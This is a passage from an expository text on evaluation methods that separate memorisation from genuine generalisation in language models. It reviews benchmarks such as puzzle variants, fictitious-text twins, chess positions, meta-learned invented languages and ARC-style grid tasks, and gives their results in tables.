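| Four ants on a square | 7/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 |

The tester needs both kinds of edit. A model with a good memory for puzzles may recognise the ant puzzle when it is rewritten about trains, and pass without reasoning. A model that fails when every ant walks clockwise may just be bad at unusual questions, although an answer of 3/4, which is correct for the original puzzle, would suggest recall. Yang and colleagues used the same principle when they built tests in which copying produced one particular wrong answer.

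The last row changes the answer without making the question strange. Four ants can move in 16 patterns, and only two of these avoid a collision. But the square is an obvious follow-up to the triangle, so a model may have memorised that answer as well.

### PHANTOM RECALL

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by editing 25 classic puzzles so that the answers changed. They wrote 149 variants by hand, each changing a number, a condition or another detail. They report that the eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the original puzzles.

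| Model | Variants answered correctly, out of 149 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |
| InternLM | 40 | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22.1% |

These models are now at least a year old, so their kinds of error are more interesting than their scores. One puzzle asks a condemned man to choose between rooms full of fire, gunmen and hungry lions. In the familiar version, the lions have not eaten for years, so they are dead. In the variant, they have not eaten for three days. One model still gave the lions as its answer, on the grounds that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. This answer keeps the old explanation by making a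 false claim about how quickly lions starve, which is strong evidence of recall.

Other errors are harder to interpret. The benchmark includes a version of the ant puzzle in which all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". Three models answered 3/4, and one of them explained that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A person might also assume the odd phrase was a mistake. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in hot, rainy weather without getting its fur wet, and the reference answer is that the dog is bald. Under the scoring rules, every other explanation is wrong, however plausible. To reduce this problem, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the open-ended variants to allow fewer answers, for example by asking whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

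The scores alone therefore don't show how much of the failure came from recall. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classified the faulty steps in the models' reasoning, such as unsupported assumptions, but their categories don't show how often a model's final answer was the original puzzle's. Because every variant changes the answer, the benchmark also can't test the prediction about wording.

The five open models scored 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points higher when the prompt told them to read the question twice, make no assumptions and use no memorised solutions. They could therefore solve at least some variants that they got wrong without those instructions.

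### Changing only the numbers

Changing numbers is easier to automate than rewriting puzzles. Mirzadeh and colleagues popularised the method with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates in which a program could replace the names and numbers. All the models they tested scored lower when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced scores by up to 65%.

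The result for numbers has held up better for some models than for others. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that GSM-Symbolic gives no conclusive evidence that strong models break down on simple problems, and that GPT-4o, for example, handled the benchmark's variations well. In a check with geometry problems from the GeoLaux benchmark, changing the numbers made no significant difference.

A result like GeoLaux's is evidence that a high score doesn't come from stored answers, because a stored answer would be wrong for the new numbers. The model could still have memorised the steps for one type of problem, since it can repeat those steps with any numbers.

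Nezhurina and colleagues found much larger effects with the problem about Alice. They made four versions using only numbers up to seven, so each needed the same easy addition, and asked each version at least 30 times with each kind of prompt. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, its score over 60 attempts would typically vary by about six percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. GPT-4 scored 48% over all four versions, and that average alone would not have revealed the gap.

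They used three control questions to rule out simpler causes. Each kept the same opening sentence but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original problem, because both count Alice and her sisters. The models did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the sentence, count Alice as a girl and add, but they could not reliably take her brother's point of view.

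These results don't match simple recall of one old answer. They don't match a general rule either, because a model with the rule should do about equally well on every version of the problem. The first version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), took the failures as a sign of severe deficits in generalisation and reasoning. This conclusion is broad for a test that used a few variations of closely related problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues list the lack of variety as a key limitation.

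Models trained to reason at length did better, but their scores still varied. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8%, although it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, with little variation, but Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out contamination for models with undisclosed training data. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

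### Factual and fictitious twins

When a question is about a text, the tester can change the facts in the text. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 questions about the introduction to each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, so each of the 1,200 factual questions has ten fictitious counterparts with the same structure.

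Replacement rules keep the twins comparable. If a text reports nine injured and five dead among 14 casualties, the new numbers also have to add up. Other rules keep events in the same order and numbers close to their original size, so that, for instance, no historical figure lives to 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, questions and replacement rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. They had to change almost half of the question-answer pairs.

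All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the fictitious texts. The table shows five of them. The two middle columns cover only questions whose answers differ between the real and fictitious texts. One is for questions that need reasoning, and the other is for questions whose answers are stated in the text.

| Model | Accuracy, factual → fictitious | Change on reasoning questions | Change on stated answers | Reasoning errors that repeated the real answer |
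|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% → 92.3% | −7.8 points | −3.1 points | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% → 90.3% | −8.0 points | −7.8 points | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% → 88.8% | −6.6 points | −5.0 points | 1.2% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9% → 75.6% | −8.1 points | −9.3 points | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 76.9% | −6.6 points | −1.9 points | 3.2% |

If the models had recalled facts instead of reasoning, many of their wrong answers about an invented space programme would have been correct for Apollo. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors on reasoning questions fit this pattern. The rate was about as low when Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only dates and numbers, so the lack of familiar names can't explain it. The prompt told the models to use only the text, which may have discouraged recall.

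So familiarity helped the models, but not mainly by letting them copy a remembered answer. It may not have helped with reasoning in particular, either. Questions whose answer is stated in the text need almost no reasoning, yet GPT-OSS 120B lost nearly as much on them as on reasoning questions, and OLMo-3 lost more on them. Much of these two models' drop could come from the difficulty of reading a text full of unfamiliar names. Claude and Llama each lost 4.7 points more on reasoning questions than on stated-answer questions, which is better evidence of an effect on reasoning.

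Models can score lower on a partly changed text than on a fully invented one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% when 80% of the names and numbers were replaced, slightly below its score when all of them were. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar pattern, although the differences were under one percentage point. This may be because a text that mixes real and invented facts can contradict what a model learned in training. A tester who wants to measure only the effect of familiarity should therefore replace all the names and numbers.

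### Chess positions graded by familiarity

Some subjects allow a tester to estimate how familiar a question is without seeing the training data. In chess, players have reached some positions thousands of times, while most possible positions have never occurred. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used a database of over 2.7 million games by strong players to create three sets of 500 positions:

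- Familiar positions each appear in at least 1,000 games.
- Intermediate positions come from ten random moves by each side and do not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have a king and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and used a chess engine to measure how much worse its move made the position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 per move and counted an illegal move as 1,000. The table shows results for two models, each run with the least reasoning its settings allowed.

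| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Intermediate | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

The rise in average loss alone doesn't show that the models relied on memory, because the positions also differ in difficulty. The average loss of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess, ranged from 4 to 54 across the three sets. Part of that range may also come from unfamiliarity, since the network learned by playing games against itself and random placements look nothing like positions from a game.

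Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence because the rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who knows how a knight moves should still know it on an unfamiliar board. The argument is good, but finding a legal move can be harder in some positions than in others. Most natural-looking moves in a standard opening are legal, whereas random placement can put the player whose turn it is in check, which makes most moves illegal. In one such position, GPT-3.5 answered with a pawn promotion and GPT-5 with a knight move, neither of which got out of check. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that future tests use rare positions matched for the pieces on the board and the number of legal moves.

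Claude's score also needs a correction. The test limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on unfamiliar positions reached that limit. Excluding those 200 lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. The remaining answers are not a random sample, but the rate is still far above the 2.2% for familiar positions.

When GPT-5 used moderate instead of minimal reasoning effort, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 on familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 on unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar loss rose from about 16 to 25. But the difference between the two losses fell from about 795 to 287, and the ratio rose only because the loss on familiar positions became so small. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that reasoning works by improving recall.

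### Variants that are harder or odder than the originals

The main problem with all these tests is that a changed question can be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory. New numbers may make the arithmetic longer, and invented names may be harder to read. A puzzle can even become harder when the change makes its answer obvious. For example, people rarely ask how likely two ants are to collide when both walk the same way, so a model may interpret the question as a less trivial one.

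Giving the variants to people is a useful check. If they find a variant as easy as the original, its logic and wording are probably not why the model fails. The people should not already know the original puzzle, or they may make the same mistake as the model.

A better way to isolate the effect of memory is to make the same kinds of edit to new puzzles that the model can't have seen. Suppose that editing famous puzzles lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 60%, and editing new ones lowers it from 80% to 70%. The edits then account for about 10 percentage points of the 35-point drop on the famous puzzles, and the other 25 points depend on the puzzles being famous. This calculation assumes that the edits add as much difficulty to the famous puzzles as to the new ones. It fails if the model already scores close to zero on the new puzzles, because its accuracy then has no room to fall.

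A tester can use templates to compare the original question with variants of it. Suppose a program makes ten variants and the model answers each of the eleven versions many times. If the original is no easier than the others and there are no ties, it has a 1 in 11 chance of getting the highest score. In a set of 100 questions, the original should come first about nine times. If it comes first 40 times, the model probably has an advantage on the originals. The tester still has to check that the program's numbers are as easy as the original ones, because people who write problems tend to choose numbers that work out neatly.

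The tester should also count how often the model gives the wrong answer expected from recall, as Tighidet and colleagues did. That answer must differ from the ones a careless reasoner would give. In the problem about Alice, a model that leaves Alice out of the count gives the number of her sisters. If that number is also the answer to a well-known version, the tester can't tell whether the model made that mistake or recalled the answer.

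### Words that a model already knows

Unknown training data also affect tests that come with their own training set, such as COGS. A pretrained language model was probably trained on thousands of sentences in which someone sees, feeds or picks up a hedgehog, so for that model COGS no longer holds out "hedgehog" as an object.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) examined this problem in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*. They replaced the words whose use COGS restricts with either new strings of letters or new symbols added to the model's vocabulary, whose internal representations pretraining had never adjusted. The pretrained model T5 did worse with both replacements, especially with the new symbols. The drop was also larger for models with more pretraining data. The researchers concluded that earlier studies had overestimated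 how well pretrained models generalise on COGS.

The drop may not come entirely from the loss of earlier exposure. An entirely new symbol is harder for a model to use than a real word, because the model has to learn it from very few examples. A new string of letters is a milder change, because it consists of pieces that the model has already seen. Berko's "wug" has the same advantage, since it sounds like an English word. To separate the two effects, a tester can also replace words that the test doesn't restrict to particular roles. If the model uses these replacements correctly after seeing them in every role, it can handle new strings, and a failure on the restricted ones is better evidence that it can't generalise to the new role.

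Tighidet and colleagues took similar care with the invented names in MemoReason. Each name had to be pronounceable and suit the kind of thing it named, and a search of Wikipedia and the web had to find no real match. But inventing words doesn't make the sentence patterns around them new. Replacing "hedgehog" with an invented word can restore the test of a word in a new role, but a model that has read ordinary English will still have seen modified subjects such as "the cake on the table".

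### Fine-tuning on known material

Even when the original training data are unknown, a tester can regain some control by training the model further on known data and choosing test questions that differ from those data in a specific way. Berglund and colleagues did this with invented celebrities, and *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mathematics.

They wrote 40 problem generators in six areas, including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator produces problems that need one specific strategy, along with their answers, and has a measure of difficulty, such as the number of letters or the size of a grid. They used these generators to create three kinds of gap between fine-tuning and test.

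| Gap | Fine-tuning includes | The test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems of the same type | Counting rectangles in an octagon | Counting rectangles in a dodecagon |
| A combination of skills | Greatest common divisors of whole numbers; roots of polynomials | Greatest common divisors of polynomials |
| A new strategy | Counting words by listing the possible cases | Counting words where it is better to count too many and subtract |

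For the first gap, they trained the model on problems up to a set difficulty and tested it on harder ones. They chose the limit so that the model solved fewer than half of the training problems before fine-tuning, which left room for improvement. For combinations, the training problems had to cover every skill that the test required, and the test problems had to require more than applying those skills one after another. Each experiment also had a test set of problems like those used in training, to show whether the fine-tuning had worked.

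Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen series. The models improved notably on harder problems of the same type, but only to a limited extent on problems that combined skills, and little or not at all on problems that required a new strategy. These results are informative because the models had practised the relevant skills, whereas a low score from a model without fine-tuning could mean that it lacked one of them.

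Sun and colleagues criticise tests that only change the numbers in a problem, because the model can often follow the same steps as before. Their templates instead vary features that alter the solution itself. For instance, changing an octagon to a dodecagon increases the number of possible rectangles to consider.

Fine-tuning does not remove what a model learned earlier. Qwen may have seen greatest common divisors of polynomials in textbooks, so a high score after fine-tuning would not prove that it combined the two skills for the first time. The tester should therefore compare scores from before and after fine-tuning. The score might still improve because practice with related problems helped the model use a method it had already memorised. To check this, the tester can fine-tune one copy of the model on both skills and another on only one of them, with the same number of examples. If only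 the copy trained on both improves on the combined problems, that copy is more likely to have combined the skills than recalled a memorised method. If both copies improve equally, the training probably helped them use what the model already knew.

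## Teaching a new rule inside the prompt

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a tester can invent a rule, show a few examples of it in the prompt, and ask the model to apply it to a new case. The model cannot have memorised the answer because the rule is new, whereas with a changed version of a famous puzzle, it may still remember the original.

### An item with invented words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and networks on a language with seven invented words. Four words stand for coloured circles, and the other three are functions that repeat or rearrange the circles. The item below uses their words and functions with new examples.

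| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif kiki dax blicket lug | red blue red green |

The question is what "wif kiki lug fep" means.

1. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "lug fep" gives blue blue blue.
2. "Kiki" puts whatever follows it ahead of whatever comes before it.
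3. The answer is therefore blue blue blue green.

Without the last example in the table, "fep" might apply to everything before it, including the result of "kiki". In that example, "kiki" moves the whole phrase "dax blicket lug", which suggests that it also moves the whole of "lug fep". Lake and Baroni included examples that settled such questions of order for the combinations they tested.

Each likely strategy gives a different answer, so a wrong answer is informative too.

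| Strategy | Answer to "wif kiki lug fep" |
|---|---|
| Applying the rules | blue blue blue green |
| Keeping the colours in the order of the words | green blue blue blue |
| Giving every word one circle | green, any colour, blue, any colour |
| Applying "fep" to everything before it | blue green blue green blue green |
| Copying the answer to "dax kiki lug" | blue red |

Lake and Baroni drew the words from a list of nine and the colours from a list of six, and assigned them at random for each participant. These lists allow about 2.7 million versions of the language. But the three functions were the same in every version, and descriptions of them may have been in language models' training data since 2023. A tester using this design now should invent new functions as well as new words.

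### How people did

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 learned from 14 examples and answered ten new questions. The examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. People gave exactly the right circles 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Someone who knew that an answer had two circles and guessed which ones would be right 2.8% of the time.

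These figures are for people who had mastered the examples. Lake and Baroni excluded another 13% of the answers because the participant had not reproduced the relevant examples within three attempts.

Many of the errors followed a pattern. In 24.4% of them, people gave every word one circle, as if "fep" were a colour. Of the errors on questions with "kiki", 23.3% kept the colours in the order of the words. A separate group of 29 people saw no examples and had to guess what seven instructions might mean. Most of them (58.6%) gave every word one circle, kept the order of the words and gave each instruction a different answer.

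People bring expectations to the test, so a designer should choose functions that violate them. "Kiki" reverses the order of two phrases and "fep" adds circles, so nobody can get these questions right by following their expectations. If "kiki" had joined the two phrases in order, a participant could have answered correctly without learning anything from the examples.

### A network trained on 100,000 small languages

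When Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on the 14 examples in the usual way, it got none of the ten questions right in any of ten runs. They also trained the same design by meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. They generated 100,000 small languages, each with its own random word meanings and functions. Every training item contained some examples and a question from one language. A word could mean red in one language and be a function in the next, so memorising its meaning did not help.

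The test language was not among the training languages, even with its words and colours renamed. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could learn the language only from the examples in its input. The best of ten runs answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers according to their probabilities, it scored 82.4%, close to the 80.7% that people scored.

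For 20% of the training questions, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with one produced by a typical human error, such as giving every word one circle. They chose that percentage to match the human error rate. The network's perfect score is therefore better evidence than its similarity to people that it learned the language from the examples.

### Practice on the test format

The obvious objection is that the network had practised this kind of test 100,000 times. The test questions and language were new, but the training languages also had four colour words and three functions, so at the level of whole languages this is close to a random split. Some of the functions were probably familiar too. In the training languages, a function that applied to a single word could only repeat it, up to eight times, so "repeat three times" almost certainly occurred often under other names.

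Lake and Baroni largely accept this. They conclude that the method works when a new language resembles the practised ones, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle languages unlike them. Their results on older benchmarks fit that conclusion. Networks trained in a similar way scored at least 99.78% on SCAN's "jump", "around right" and "opposite right" splits and 99.13% on COGS's lexical cases, but zero on SCAN's length split and COGS's three structural cases. However, the best network on the invented language could also infer some rules absent from its training.

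Lake and Baroni also defend practice as a legitimate way to acquire the skill. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and people need years of schooling to master mathematics and logic. Lake and Baroni do not claim that their training procedure resembles childhood.

This is a reasonable answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about what neural networks can do at all, but it doesn't show how far the skill extends. To find out, a tester could hold out a whole kind of function, for example by removing from the training languages every function that reverses the order of its parts, and then testing one.

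The network's score on the "jump" split shows that it learned to read a word's meaning from the examples, but not that it could use a word it had seen only in isolation. To create many small tasks from SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of six words and six actions in 95% of the training episodes. In about 8% of episodes, "jump" would by chance take the place of another verb and also mean JUMP. The network could then practise answering "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP, which the split was designed to hold out. It could not simply store this meaning, because "jump" meant something else in most episodes.

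### Combining transformations of shapes

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to pictures. Each puzzle has a hidden set of rules for changing coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid. In one puzzle, objects of one shape rotate clockwise, objects of one colour move one cell right, and objects near a particular other object grow left. An object with two of these features undergoes both changes.

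The prompt contains 12 examples, six with one change and six with two. The model then has to draw an object after all three changes, a combination that no example shows. In a control version, the prompt instead contains three examples of that combination.

| Model | Examples show all three changes | Examples show one or two changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
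| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-weight model trained on similar puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model, trained further on the examples in the test puzzles | – | 78.2% |
| 5.7-million-weight model trained by meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The smallest model did far better than the three general-purpose ones, but it had trained on almost 83,000 puzzles in this format, while they had only the prompt. Extra training on the examples in the test puzzles raised the 8-billion-weight model's score from 0.7% to 78.2%, even though none of those examples showed all three changes.

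The test combinations were also only partly new, because every pair of changes in them had occurred in training. There are five kinds of change (moving, rotating, reflecting, growing and recolouring), which make ten sets of three. Mondorf and colleagues used eight sets for training and two for testing. Each pair belongs to three of the ten sets, so at least one set containing it was always used for training. The prompt also showed each pair that the test needed. The small model had mainly learned to get from two changes to three. Over four ways of dividing the sets, it averaged 86.7% with all the examples, 75.3% without the examples of single changes, and only 21.0%, with wide variation, without the examples of pairs.

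The general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Mondorf and colleagues ran o3-mini at low effort to save money, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) built a larger generator with 28 transformations that can follow one another in any order. Small networks trained from scratch did well on familiar combinations but consistently failed on new ones. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report similar failures in frontier language models given the task in the prompt.

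In their main experiments, the network receives a code that specifies which transformations to apply, like a command in SCAN, so it does not have to infer the rule from examples. The generator avoids transformations that a combination of others could always replace. Some sequences may still be equivalent, like the mirror cells in the addition table, because certain transformations give the same result in either order.

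### ARC-AGI and its hidden tasks

Mondorf's puzzles are a simplified form of ARC-AGI, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019 as ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must work out the result for a new grid. The changes rely on basic ideas such as objects, numbers and spatial relations. Every task has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by learning just one.

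*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original collection has 1,000 tasks, of which Chollet published 800 and kept the rest hidden. In a 2024 competition on 100 private tasks, the best program got about 54% right. It used a language model fine-tuned on similar puzzles and trained it further on the examples in each test task. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different set of 100 tasks. This set was "semi-private", because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers.

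On the successor, ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. If the hidden tasks did not leak, GPT-5.6 Sol can't have memorised their answers and must have worked out from a few examples how to produce the right grid for nearly every task. This result makes it hard to defend the claim that language models can't learn new rules of this kind from a prompt.

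The score doesn't show how much the model relied on practice with similar puzzles. Developers can train on the published tasks and generate many more. One public dataset adds 1,000 new examples for each of 400 published tasks, and other collections contain new tasks in the same style. Hidden tasks rule out recall of particular answers, but they have the same format and basic ideas as the public ones. As with Lake and Baroni's small languages, a high score shows that a model can learn new rules of a kind it may have practised extensively.

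That ability is still useful, and a tester can find out how far it extends by presenting the same tasks in an unfamiliar form. Models usually receive the grids as tables of digits, one for each colour. Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols leaves the rule unchanged, so a model that has learned to find such rules should do about as well. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have overfitted to the usual digits on both ARC-AGI-1 (the original benchmark) and ARC-AGI-2. A tester could also invent rules about sounds or made-up card games, which a model has had less chance to practise.

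### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A correct grid can come from a different rule than the designer intended. Beger and colleagues tested this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 ideas, such as "above and below". They asked three models to write down the rule along with the grid, and compared the models' rules with rules people wrote in an earlier study. They classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but relies on a different idea) or incorrect.

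In one task, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the digits that occurred least often and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's digit and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

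| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models in this comparison received digits and could run Python code, while people saw pictures. People given digits might have used some of the same tricks. The human figure is also uncertain, because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for roughly 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's.

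An unintended rule, like plain addition in the table with 55 training cells, fits the examples and was not excluded by the designer. It is not evidence of memorisation. Better examples can often solve the problem. In the middle-colour task, a test grid whose middle colour is not the second smallest of the rare digits would have exposed Claude's rule. Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols would remove numerical order.

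Asking a model to state the rule can also show that it recognised the rule even when its answer was wrong, which scoring the answers alone would miss. When the models received pictures, o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. Gemini produced 5.8% of the grids correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the tasks.

### Scoring a program that the model writes

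In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) propose scoring only the rule. The model sees every example in a small dataset and writes a program that reproduces them. No examples are held out, so it doesn't matter whether the model has seen some of the combinations before. A program that only lists the examples scores zero, even though it gets all the answers right.

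Their task turns a string of four letters into a four-by-four grid. Each position in the string has two possible letters, which makes 16 strings, and each letter determines four of the 16 cells. Xu and colleagues convert the program into a table of what each letter or group of letters does. The size of the table is the number of letters plus the number of cells in all its entries. Each wrong answer adds 20, because the table then needs a separate entry with that string's four letters and all 16 cells. If the total is L, the score is

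C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

| Program | Size of table | Wrong answers | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each letter separately | 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| The same, with one wrong answer | 40 | 1 | 60 | 93 |
| Treats the letters as two pairs | 8 × (2 + 8) = 80 | 0 | 80 | 86 |
| Lists all 16 examples | 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 | 0 | 320 | 0 |

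The score depended heavily on which cells each letter controlled. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for random cells. It made fewer than one error per 16 examples in every version, so its low scores came from programs that listed examples instead of separating the letters. All four versions contain the same evidence about which letter controls which cell. A lack of programming skill is unlikely to explain such results, because the four models that Xu and colleagues checked nearly always wrote a correct program when told the rule in words.

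A low score still doesn't show that a model can only memorise. A model may list all 16 examples because that is a safe way to reproduce them, even if it could have found something shorter. Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary test in which models saw eight of the examples and had to produce the grid for a new string. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right grid 86.7% of the time for square blocks, but its programs for the same version averaged only 1.9. Guessing all 16 cells would almost never work, so the model had learned something about the letters that its programs did not express. Berko's preschoolers could likewise form "wugs", though few could have explained the rule for English plurals.

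### Whether the stated rule is the one used

A model may also state a rule that it did not use. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined, but a model could have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that writing a rule and producing an answer may be different processes, with no established link between them.

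A tester can check a stated rule by using it to predict new answers. For the task about top and bottom objects, the tester can make a grid with the two smallest shapes in the middle and give it to Gemini with the original examples in a fresh conversation, without asking for a rule. If Gemini removes the two smallest shapes, it is probably using the rule it stated earlier. If it removes the top and bottom objects, it is using something closer to the intended rule. The test needs repeating because models change their rules between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test cases three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category on about 55% of the cases they could compare.

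## Checking the test and reading its scores

Pencil and paper were enough to find each rival's score on the ten-by-ten addition table. For a benchmark with thousands of sentences, the tester writes each rival as a program and runs it on the test before training any network. If a program that does not contain the rule scores well, the tester needs to fix the split.

### Running the rivals

The simplest alternative to a learned rule is exact lookup, which should score zero. A higher score means test items have leaked into the training set. The tester should run the lookup again after removing differences in spacing, capital letters and the order of terms, because items that differ only in these ways are the same item.

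A nearest-neighbour program copies the answer from the most similar training item. Its score depends on how it measures similarity, so the tester tries several measures, such as shared words and number of edits, and keeps the best score. A stronger version of the program also swaps the words that differ between the training item and the test item.

A fragment-matching program cuts the training questions into pieces, pairs each piece with the part of the answer it produces, and joins stored pieces to answer new questions. The tester varies the minimum piece size. If the program passes with a three-word minimum, a network could also pass by joining pieces that large, so its success would be little evidence that it can join smaller ones.

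The last comparison is with a trained model that sees only part of each question. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cites a study by Gururangan and colleagues (2018) in which a model that saw only the second sentence scored 67%. Guessing would score about a third, so the wording of the second sentence gave away many of the answers.

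Habibi and colleagues showed a similar leak in a test of database queries. The model receives a request in English and a schema, which lists the names of the tables and columns in a database. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema names a table "backup" with a column "website", and the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. Because the request uses synonyms of the names in the schema, a model should have to read the schema to find the right names. Habibi and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one with schemas and one without.

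| Schema in training | Schema in the test | Correct table and column names | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| No | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| Yes | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

The model in the first row never saw a schema but still got nearly 94% of the names right, presumably because it had learned which column name usually goes with each synonym. A tester could prevent this by pairing the same request with different schemas, so that "url" means "website" in one database and "link" in another.

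The other model seems to have relied on the schema, since it did so badly without one (third row). But part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt, since adding a schema also hurt the model that had never seen one.

### Calibrating a test with Memory Dial

A lookup program only memorises, whereas a real network partly memorises and partly generalises. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) train otherwise identical language models under different amounts of pressure to memorise. A tester could run a test on such models to find out how far memorisation raises its scores.

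A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Ordinary training minimises a loss, L₁, which is small when the correct token has a high probability. Memory Dial adds a second loss, L₂, which divides all the logits by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 before the conversion and so makes the probabilities more extreme. The combined loss is

L = (1 − α) × L₁ + α × L₂.

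Training is ordinary at α = 0. Raising α towards 1 strengthens the updates for answers to which the model already gives a high probability, especially for items that recur in training.

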